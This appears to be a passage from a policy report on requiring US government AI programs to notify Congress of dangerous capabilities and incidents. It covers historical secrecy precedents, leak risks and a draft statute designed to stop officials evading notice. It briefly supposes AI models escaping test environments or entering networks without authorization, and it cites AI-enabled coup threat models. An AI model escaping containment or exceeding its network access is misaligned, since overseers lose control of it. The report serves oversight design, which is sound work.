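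A committee can subpoena records, but it needs some idea of what to ask for. It could request the records of every hacking test from the past six months without knowing about the one in March. A laboratory that had hidden the result would then have to produce it, openly refuse, or break the law again. However, the majority party usually controls subpoenas, and its members may not want to embarrass a president from their own party.

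Enforcing a subpoena against the executive is also slow. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official for contempt of Congress, and it normally declines when the president has claimed executive privilege. A committee can instead ask a court to order compliance. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after a new president had taken office and the two sides had reached a settlement. During a delay that long, developers might build several successors to a dangerous AI model.

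To sue, individual legislators must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members of Congress challenged a law that let the president cancel particular spending items after signing a bill, arguing that it made their votes less effective. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because the injury belonged to Congress as an institution and was too abstract and widely shared. It also gave some weight to the lack of authorization from either chamber. A year later, the Court struck down the same law in a case brought by a city and others who stood to lose money.

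The dismissed inspectors general had lost their jobs, so they could at least get a judge to find that Trump had broken the law. A missed AI notice might not injure anyone so directly. If the laboratory hid its March test, a member of the armed services committee could complain only about not being told, and *Raines* makes that a weak basis for a lawsuit.

Legislators can answer that being denied information they have a right to is a more personal injury than having their votes diluted. An old law requires agencies to give information to any seven members of the House oversight committee who request it. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that members could sue under this law over records of Trump's lease on a Washington hotel. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, but the members dropped the case in 2023 and the Court vacated the ruling, so whether members can sue under the law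 remains unsettled.

Congress could improve its chances by authorizing each chamber to sue over a missed notice, since a chamber can claim the institutional injury that the six members in *Raines* could not. It could also make the breach easy to prove. A section of the Senate defense bill, on Pentagon reviews of outside projects that might interfere with military operations, provides that missing a deadline "shall constitute an unreasonable delay", a phrase courts already use when deciding whether to order a slow agency to act. Similar wording in an AI statute would avoid a dispute over how much delay was reasonable, but the House or Senate would still have to learn of the March test before it could sue.

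## Secrecy and the AI race: what telling legislators could cost

A duty to notify is worth enforcing only if notice does more good than harm, and officials have a serious argument that sometimes it does not. Everyone who hears a secret might reveal it, and a stolen AI model is unusually easy to use. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte. A foreign spy service that heard of a breakthrough would know which laboratory to target, and its government could use the stolen model without a giant data center. Disclosure would also be hard to reverse, because once rivals know that a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that every copy is gone.

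### The atomic bomb briefings of 1944

By 1944 the managers of the Manhattan Project, the usual example of a secret kept from Congress, needed more money than they could easily hide. They had been drawing on funds for the Army Corps of Engineers and on an account called Expediting Production. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, called it a "constant problem" to get the money from Congress while protecting the secret.

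On 18 February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush told Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House what the Manhattan Project was for. On 10 June, Stimson and Bush told four senators: the two party leaders and the senior member from each party on the military spending subcommittee. The leaders helped pass the funding without a debate on its purpose. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the 1944 sum at $800 million and the number of legislators who knew at eight, one more than the seven told in these two briefings. Patterson recalled that officials had mentioned the project to a House subcommittee in secret sessions, but only "in a general way".

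Stimson briefed the leaders more than a year after work had begun on the main plants. He did so because he needed their help, and he did not ask them to judge the project. In 1943 he had persuaded Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, to stop looking into a plant in Washington State. Truman got a full explanation only after he became president.

None of the seven leaders is known to have leaked the secret. According to Shortform's *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress*, Rayburn later recalled that another congressman had almost given it to a reporter, and that Rayburn had stopped publication by appealing to the reporter's patriotism. The serious leaks came from inside the project, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. The episode is good evidence that a few legislators can keep a very large secret, but it comes from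 a war in which the press accepted censorship and both parties wanted the project to succeed.

### The surveillance program

After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some Americans' communications without the court orders the law normally required. The White House first briefed the heads of the intelligence committees on 25 October 2001, three weeks after the program began. A 2009 review by five inspectors general counted 17 briefings for members of Congress before The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005.

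The members could not discuss what they heard with their staff. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, raised concerns in a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without advice. He kept a sealed copy of the letter but could do little else.

The secret came out through the executive branch. The Times relied on current and former officials, and Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had called the newspaper. The tight secrecy had also hidden mistakes from the executive branch. At first, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's legal opinions office who knew about the program. When others read his work, they found serious factual and legal flaws, and in March 2004 the department's leaders refused to certify that the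 program was lawful.

### Who leaks

Members of Congress have leaked military secrets. In June 1943 Representative Andrew May told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too shallow. The admiral in charge of the Pacific submarines later blamed May for the loss of ten submarines and 800 men, though nobody can confirm that estimate. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, revealed on television that American scientists were working on the hydrogen bomb, before Truman had decided whether to pursue it. Johnson's remark is the closest precedent for what AI officials fear, because his committee was entitled to such secrets.

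The table lists some later cases from both branches.

| Year | What came out | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Details of the capture of the *Achille Lauro* hijackers | Oliver North of the National Security Council staff, according to Newsweek |
| 1995 | The CIA's ties to a Guatemalan colonel linked to killings | Representative Robert Torricelli |
| 2002 | Two messages the NSA intercepted the day before the September 2001 attacks | Never proven; investigators focused on Senator Richard Shelby, who denied it |
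| 2010 | Military reports and diplomatic cables | Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst |
| 2013 | NSA surveillance programs | Edward Snowden, a contractor |
| 2023 | Assessments of the war in Ukraine | Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman |

In 1987, Oliver North cited the *Achille Lauro* leak as a reason not to trust Congress with secrets. Newsweek then identified him as its source for the leak.

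The largest known leaks came from the executive branch, but that does not prove legislators are more careful. About four million people have been eligible for classified information in recent years, and almost all of them work for the executive or its contractors. Congress has 535 voting members and a comparatively small number of cleared aides, so it could leak less in total and still leak more per person. Investigators also fail to identify many leakers.

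A legislature deciding whether to require notice should ask how much the extra recipients would raise the risk of a leak. In the next table, each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the secret within a year, independently of the others, though that figure is invented.

| Insiders | Chance of a leak with no notice | With 40 recipients as careful as insiders | With 40 recipients ten times as likely to leak | With 8 recipients ten times as likely to leak |
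|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 65% | 75% | 66% |
| 20 | 2% | 6% | 34% | 10% |

Telling legislators adds little risk of a leak when a thousand people already know the secret, but much more when only 20 do, especially if legislators are less careful. Many people would probably know about a frontier training program, since it needs engineers, data center staff and contractors. A single alarming test result could be known to only a few.

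### The Iran strikes and the Caracas raid

In June 2025, after American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites, news outlets reported a preliminary intelligence assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. The White House responded by saying it would share less classified information with Congress. Officials had recently posted the assessment on a system used to share documents with Congress, so the leak could plausibly have come from Congress. But many executive officials also had the document, and the administration announced the limits without publicly proving who leaked it. The leak also came after the strikes, so it is weak evidence about the danger of notifying Congress beforehand.

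The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 is a better case for not telling Congress in advance. A leak could have killed American troops or given Maduro time to flee. Trump cited the risk of leaks from Congress, and Rubio argued that the timing had depended on conditions nobody could predict days ahead. But the administration could still have called the Gang of Eight as the aircraft took off. Semafor reported that The New York Times and The Washington Post had learned of the raid shortly before it began and held back their stories, although the Times later denied having verified details. If that report was right, journalists knew about the raid before the congressional committees did. Whether telling the eight leaders would have endangered the raid is conjecture.

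Few AI milestones would pose this problem for officials. A model that passes a hacking test will still have that ability days later, and no troops are in the middle of an operation while a committee reads the notice.

### What a rival could do with a notice

AI does carry a risk that a raid does not, because a rival could respond over months or years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country that feared a rival would gain decisive control of advanced AI would sabotage the rival's project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and moving on, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If it is right, a leaked notice that an American model could automate AI research might provoke an attack.

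A foreign government that learned of a milestone might steal the work, speed up its own program or sabotage a training run, and the evidence is stronger for some of these responses than for others. Theft has a clear precedent in the Soviet spying at Los Alamos. Acceleration does too, since the United States committed to work on the hydrogen bomb about four months after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test. The precedents for sabotage, such as the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, come mainly from nuclear programs. Using them to predict sabotage of a training run also requires predicting how a foreign government would interpret a milestone that experts might dispute.

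The deterrence argument also assumes that rivals can already see a good deal. Large data centers are hard to hide, and Barnett notes that so few researchers can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret program unnoticed. A foreign government might therefore learn little from a notice that such a program exists, but it could learn much more from one that describes a training method or a gap in the laboratory's defenses.

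Legislators might also respond to a notice by demanding faster progress. The Joint Committee did so in 1949, and the U.S.-China commission urged a race to advanced AI in 2024. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the government instead needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Pressure to race also comes from the executive branch. Gibbons quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

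Secrecy can increase the pressure too. In the late 1950s, Senator Stuart Symington and others demanded more missiles because they thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. President Eisenhower had secret photographs from spy planes that cast doubt on this but would not release them. By 1961, satellite pictures had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. Legislators who hear mostly about a rival's AI progress, and little about their own government's, could also wrongly conclude that the rival is far ahead.

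### The cryptography findings of 2026

In December 2026, a result that officials considered dangerous to disclose became public. Researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said that they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and that they saw no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Talks with the administration had stayed secret for months, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

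Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic had held off since October and Google since November. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

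There are good reasons to keep the methods secret. A foreign government could use them to read private messages before companies replaced the encryption, and attackers who learned only that a weakness exists would know it was worth searching for. Opponents of secrecy reply that others will find the same mathematics. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and the two companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Neither side can show how much time secrecy would gain.

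Giving the public only partial information also caused problems. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Neither the agency nor the companies named the systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) described the speculation that followed, including fears that banks and major parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

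These were private companies' results, so a duty limited to state AI programs would not have covered them. But they show how little a first notice has to reveal. Officials could have told the intelligence committees the substance of the December announcement months earlier, in a secure room, with much less risk than announcing it publicly. It is unclear whether they did. The agency must already inform those committees about intelligence activities, but a lawyer could argue that a company's discovery is not one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". In practice, that would leave the decision to the executive branch unless Congress wrote its own rule.

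### Limiting the cost of notice

The contents of a notice can vary with the recipient, as they did in 1944. Suppose a government model finds a way to break a common form of encryption. The full committee could learn that the model has passed the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, that the laboratory has restricted access, and which official is responsible. Two or three cleared aides could inspect the test results at the laboratory and confirm that the summary is fair. No legislator would need to know the method, so if the notice leaked, a rival would learn that the ability existed but not how to reproduce it. Withholding the method would protect against theft better than against sabotage, since knowing that the ability exists might be enough to alarm a foreign government.

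For the rare result that only a few people know, the first notice could go to the leaders of the relevant committees, much as with waived programs. Rockefeller's letter shows why each leader should be able to bring a technical aide. Four leaders with one aide each would make eight recipients, the number in the last column of the leak table.

A short delay in notifying Congress is reasonable when officials can name the event that will end it. If a thief is still inside a laboratory's network, for example, investigators may need ten days to trace the intrusion before more people hear about it. The race with China has no foreseeable end, so officials could use it to excuse a delay as open-ended as Reagan's in the Iran affair. Sending Congress written reasons at the start, as officials now do with the Gang of Eight, would make such a delay harder.

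Keeping a secret among a few officials also carries risks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could demand exclusive access to powerful AI on security grounds, then use it for weapons, hacking and political strategy until they could seize power. It recommends sharing information about models' capabilities and building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. The argument is as speculative as the forecast of sabotage, because it concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and no such coup has happened. A legislature that treats either forecast as a reason for policy should give the other similar weight.

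There is better evidence for the more ordinary harm from secrecy. The surveillance program ran for more than two years on a legal analysis that few people could check. VandeHei reports that the NSA now examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Members of Congress are drafting laws to create a public regulator for the companies that make these models. Members who don't know about the NSA's reviews could duplicate them or accidentally abolish them.

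## The cases compared, and a draft statute built from them

Congress has already enacted most of the provisions that a duty to report AI milestones would need, but in unrelated laws. The first table shows what triggers each duty to notify legislators and who must be notified. Its last row covers Senator Gillibrand's bill. Britain has no row because its law does not require anyone to notify Parliament when a particular event occurs.

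| Law | Trigger | Who decides that it was met | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy (1946) | No particular event | Atomic Energy Commission | "Currently" | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy |
| Covert action | A presidential finding | The president | Before the operation, or "in a timely fashion" | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight |
| Sensitive military cyber operations | An operation rated medium or high risk | Military planners | 48 hours afterward | Defense committees |
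| Pentagon special access programs | Start of a program | Defense secretary | 30 days before | Defense committees |
| Intelligence agencies' controlled access programs | A new compartment, or transfer of a capability | Agency head | Before the act | Intelligence and appropriations committees, party leaders |
| Weapon costs (Nunn-McCurdy) | Unit cost growth of 15% (current baseline) or 30% (original) | Service secretary | 45 days from the manager's report or the quarter's end | Congress |
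| Major cyber incidents | An incident that meets the budget office's definition | The agency | 7 days from a "reasonable basis" | Several committees |
| Guantanamo transfers (2014) | A planned transfer | Defense secretary | 30 days before | Eight committees |
| German intelligence | An event "of particular significance" | The government | None | Bundestag panel |
| S. 4656 (bill) | First deployment in a category, or an incident | Defense secretary or supplier | 15 days before, or 7 days after discovery or a supplier's report | Armed services committees |

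The second table covers exceptions, sanctions, and the ways officials have avoided notice or could avoid it.

| Law | Exception | Sanction | Means of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy (1946) | None | None | Waiting for firmer facts |
| Covert action | Limited or delayed notice, with reasons | No money without a finding | Open-ended delay; the "traditional military activity" label |
| Sensitive military cyber operations | Covert actions; exercises to which affected countries consent | None | Low risk ratings |
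| Pentagon special access programs | Waiver of a report's contents | The program may not start | Using ordinary secrecy instead |
| Controlled access programs | Some urgent transfers and reorganizations | No national intelligence money before notice | Keeping a new ability in an old compartment |
| Weapon costs | Software and other exempt pathways | Contract freeze; presumed termination | New baselines; changed quantities |
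| Major cyber incidents | None | None | Calling the incident minor; raising the threshold |
| Guantanamo transfers | None | Spending ban | Claiming constitutional authority |
| German intelligence | Sources, privacy and internal decisions | Public finding of breach, or a court case | Judging the event insignificant |
| S. 4656 (bill) | 48 hours afterward in "extraordinary circumstances" | None | Telling only the Pentagon; reusing an approved category |

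In every row, the executive or its supplier first decides whether the trigger was met. In eight of the ten rows, officials can avoid notice by how they label, rate or measure the event before any deadline starts, so a shorter deadline would not help. Even Nunn-McCurdy, which leaves the least room for argument, depends on numbers that officials can influence.

The stronger duties are tied to something officials need, such as a signature, money or permission to start. This gives officials a reason to comply, though it did not stop the Bergdahl transfer. The bigger gap for AI is that no enacted law in the table specifically requires a government laboratory to report an unexpected ability in its own model. S. 4656 comes closest, but it covers only the Pentagon.

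### An illustrative draft

The clauses below are a construction, not an existing bill, and Congress could reasonably choose other numbers. "The committee" means whichever recipient Congress picks.

| Clause | Draft text | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | This Act covers every AI model that a federal agency trains, owns or directs, or that a contractor trains for one, whatever its label or level of secrecy. | Section 3348a of title 50, on secret programs outside other laws |
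| General duty | Agencies shall keep the committee fully and currently informed about covered models. | Atomic Energy Act |
| Training | A senior official shall sign an authorization before a run brings a model's total compute to 10^26 operations, and before each fourfold increase. The run may start 15 days after the committee receives it. | Covert action findings; the 15-day wait in S. 4656 |
| Capability | Agencies shall test for each ability listed in this Act when a training run ends and before first use. Notice is due within 7 days of evidence that a model has reached a listed level. | S. 4656; Nunn-McCurdy's numerical thresholds |
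| Use | Notice is due 15 days before more than 25 people use a model, before any use lasting over 14 days, and before anyone connects it to a weapon, a surveillance system or a live network. | S. 4656, extended to internal deployment |
| Authority | Notice is due within 7 days of a decision to let a model take a listed action without a person's approval. | The written approvals in S. 4656 |
| Incident | Notice is due within 7 days of anyone responsible for a model, including a contractor, having a reasonable basis to believe that a listed incident has occurred. A full report is due 30 days later. | Federal cyber incident law |
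| Contents | A notice shall give the dates of the event and its discovery, any test results, the safeguards, and the responsible official. | S. 4656 |
| Delay | An agency head may delay a notice by up to 10 days to prevent exceptionally grave damage to national security, but shall send the committee's leaders written reasons at once. | Section 119a of title 10; covert action law |
| Late notice | No money may go to training or using the model until the committee has had a late notice for as many days as it was late, up to 30. | Nunn-McCurdy's contract freeze |

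For hacking, the listed levels could be taking control of two, four, six, or eight out of ten protected test networks without human help. The incident list would include theft of model weights, escape from a test environment, and unauthorized entry into a network.

The contents clause follows the U.S. Senate bill in requiring both the date of an incident and the date of its discovery. With both dates, an aide can see whether a laboratory was slow to notice a problem or slow to report it. The late-notice clause is milder than Nunn-McCurdy's, which freezes contracts for at least 30 days even if a report is one day late. Under such a freeze, a laboratory director who had just missed a deadline might say nothing rather than lose a month's work.

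### Protections against redefinition

Officials could still avoid many of these notices by changing what the words and numbers refer to. Seven further clauses would make that harder.

| Protection | Draft text | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definitions | Only Congress may raise a threshold or narrow a definition in this Act. Agencies may apply stricter ones. | The reverse of the cyber incident law, which lets the budget office define "major" |
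| Original baseline | Each report shall compare the program's best model with its first reported model on the same tests. No later model replaces that baseline. | Nunn-McCurdy, without its exception for resets |
| Changed tests and labels | Notice is due 15 days before an agency changes a required test or its conditions, or renames, splits, merges, moves, reclassifies or closes a program. The old test shall continue beside the new one for a year. | Sections 119 of title 10 and 3091a of title 50 |
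| Aggregation | Compute, spending and users count together across agencies, contractors and versions of a model. Compute that one model uses to write training data for another counts toward the second. | Nunn-McCurdy's "all planned increments or spirals"; the FRONTIER Act |
| Named officials | The program head, the laboratory director, the head of testing and the contractor's senior manager each owe every notice. One notice satisfies the duty for all of them, and nobody may order them not to send it. | Section 3091a's named control officers |
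| Signed statement | Within 15 days of each quarter's end, all four shall sign a statement that no trigger has occurred, apart from any they list with the date of notice. | The 90-day certificates in the Gillibrand and Banks bill |
| Skipped tests | If a required test has no valid result 30 days after it was due, the model counts as having the ability, and notice is due within 7 days. | Nunn-McCurdy's presumption of termination |

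Fixed definitions become outdated. If routine science models someday need 10^26 operations, the committee will receive notices it doesn't need. Congress could correct the threshold in the defense act it passes every year. Letting agencies raise the threshold themselves would be quicker, but they could use that power to avoid sending an awkward notice.

The Department of Defense version of the cost rules lets a program reset its original baseline after a critical breach. The draft's baseline clause omits this exception. Congress would still learn of later gains without a reset, because the draft lists several levels for each ability. For example, the agency would have to send another notice when a model that could break into three test networks becomes able to break into five. Once a model breaks into all ten, the test can no longer show improvement, so the agency should add a harder test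 and keep the old scores in its reports.

The clause on changed tests requires notice but does not forbid the change, because old tests become too easy and questions can leak into a model's training data. In section 119, the U.S. Code already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress promptly when it changes its policy for designating special access programs, so a change of rules can be reportable even if no program changes. Closing a program is on the list because officials could end one project and restart the work under another name. When a weapon is canceled after a critical breach, the U.S. Code requires the defense secretary to explain to Congress how the military will meet the need without it. An AI agency could similarly have to say where the model, its weights and its staff are going.

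The coverage and aggregation clauses would need to apply to contracts that agencies signed before the law passed. S. 4656 would give the Pentagon 90 days to add a reporting clause to existing contracts, and the same deadline would work for other agencies.

Naming four officials makes it harder to withhold notice, since all four would have to go along with an order like Reagan's in 1986. Intelligence law has a weaker form of this requirement. Under section 3091a of the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must certify each year whether the creation of each controlled access program, and any substantial change to it, is justified, and must identify a control officer for each program. The draft would require signatures every quarter from people closer to the test results.

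All four might still agree to say nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for staff who object. It would resolve complaints as well as record them, and a surrogate would argue the case so that the employee could remain anonymous. A surrogate with clearance could also speak to the committee's aides.

When a test is skipped, the draft would presume that the AI model has the dangerous ability, a rule modeled on the presumption that a defense program will be terminated after a critical cost breach. The defense secretary can overcome the presumption of termination by signing a certificate, and usually does, but only a valid test result would overcome the draft's presumption.

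### Choosing the clock and the recipients

Congress could set the deadline for reporting a new ability in several ways. A seven-day deadline would give a laboratory time to repeat a surprising test and write a page about it. Immediate notice would prevent managers from withholding the result. The government's CRITIC system for urgent intelligence offers a model. According to a 1979 description summarized by Hastings-Woodhouse, the National Security Agency delivered each CRITIC message to every recipient at once. The drawback is that the committee would receive raw results, some of them wrong.

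A third option would set no deadline but bar further training or use of the model until the committee received notice. This would give the laboratory a reason to notify quickly and avoid disputes over when staff discovered the ability. But if the model was finished and unused, the committee might wait indefinitely. Seven days is the best default for a test result, while immediate notice would suit an ongoing incident, such as a model that has escaped onto a network.

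The simplest recipients are the committees that already authorize and fund each agency. They know its programs and can cut its budget. However, an agency could change who heard about a model by moving it, for example from a civilian laboratory to the Pentagon. A handful of party and committee leaders would be more secure and would stay the same wherever the model went. But they would have little time for test scores and could do little alone if they objected.

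A joint committee on AI would also stay the same when a program moved, and it could hire technical staff. The Center for American Progress calls for one to address the danger of automated AI research. On 7 December, Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) proposed a bipartisan joint committee with "full power to pass laws" and oversee the AI industry, citing the nuclear precedent of the 1940s. In November, in a letter about the race for majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) had suggested a Senate select committee that would work alongside the existing committees. Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

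These proposals respond mainly to private AI development. A committee created to oversee "the industry" might not have clear jurisdiction over a secret model at an Energy Department laboratory, so its founding resolution should name government AI programs.

Congress has rejected a similar idea before. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) describes how the 9/11 Commission cited the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as the model for an intelligence committee that would combine expertise with the powers to authorize and spend money. That October, the Senate reformed its committees without adopting the proposal, and neither chamber's intelligence reform bill included it, as the Congressional Research Service recorded. Existing committees would have had to give up some of their power, which is probably the main obstacle to an AI committee too.

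A joint committee might also grow too close to the programs it oversees, as critics said of the atomic energy committee. Sending each notice to the committees that fund the agency as well would reduce that risk. This would add recipients, but the existing committees would keep their powers and might object less to a new one. Until Congress creates a joint committee, the draft could name the funding committees and the four party leaders as recipients.

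### One program under the draft

Suppose the draft is law by 2028, and an Energy Department laboratory and a contractor are building a model together. The last column covers the case in which Congress enacted the basic clauses without the seven protections and officials took every opportunity to avoid notifying it.

| Date | Event | Notice under the draft | Without the protections |
|---|---|---|---|
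| 3 January | The contractor has trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. The laboratory authorizes another 8 × 10^25 on the same model. | Authorization sent that day; training may start on 18 January | None, because officials treat the two stages as separate models |
| 20 April | Training ends. Staff skip the required test for help with biological weapons. | By 27 May | None, because there is no result |
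| 1 May | The model takes control of three of ten protected networks. | By 8 May | None, because the agency has raised the first level to five |
| 16 June | The laboratory plans to replace the hacking test on 1 July with a ten-minute "resilience check". | That day | None |
| 1 July | An updated model breaks into seven networks on the old test and one on the new test. | By 8 July | None, because only the new test counts |
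| 1 September | Two hundred engineers start using the model to write software, in what managers call a user trial. | By 17 August | None, because the agency has defined trials as testing |
| 5 October | The contractor discovers that the model has entered another agency's network, but does not tell the laboratory until December. | By 12 October, with a full report by 11 November | Perhaps December, because officials count only from when the laboratory heard |

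Without the protections, the committee could hear nothing specific until December. By then the model would have been in daily use for three months, and its official test scores would make it look worse at hacking than before. Few officials would use all of these arguments, but two of them, the higher first level and the new test, would be enough to hide the growth in the model's hacking ability.

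The October row depends on the clause that names several officials. The laboratory could not report what it did not know, but the contractor's senior manager would also have to give notice and could send it directly to the committee through a secure channel.

Under the full draft, the committee would receive eight documents about these events, plus the quarterly statements. A small staff could read them all. Officials usually know weeks ahead when a training run or a new test will begin, so they could file early and keep the 15-day waits from delaying the program.

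The quarterly statement due on 15 July would come a week after the notice about the seven networks. If the laboratory had withheld that result, the head of testing, who had both sets of scores, could hardly sign the statement and later claim not to have known.

The draft would still miss some capabilities. If engineers noticed in September that the model was unusually good at persuading people, but the Act did not list persuasion, no deadline would apply. The general duty would cover the discovery, but officials would decide whether it was worth reporting.
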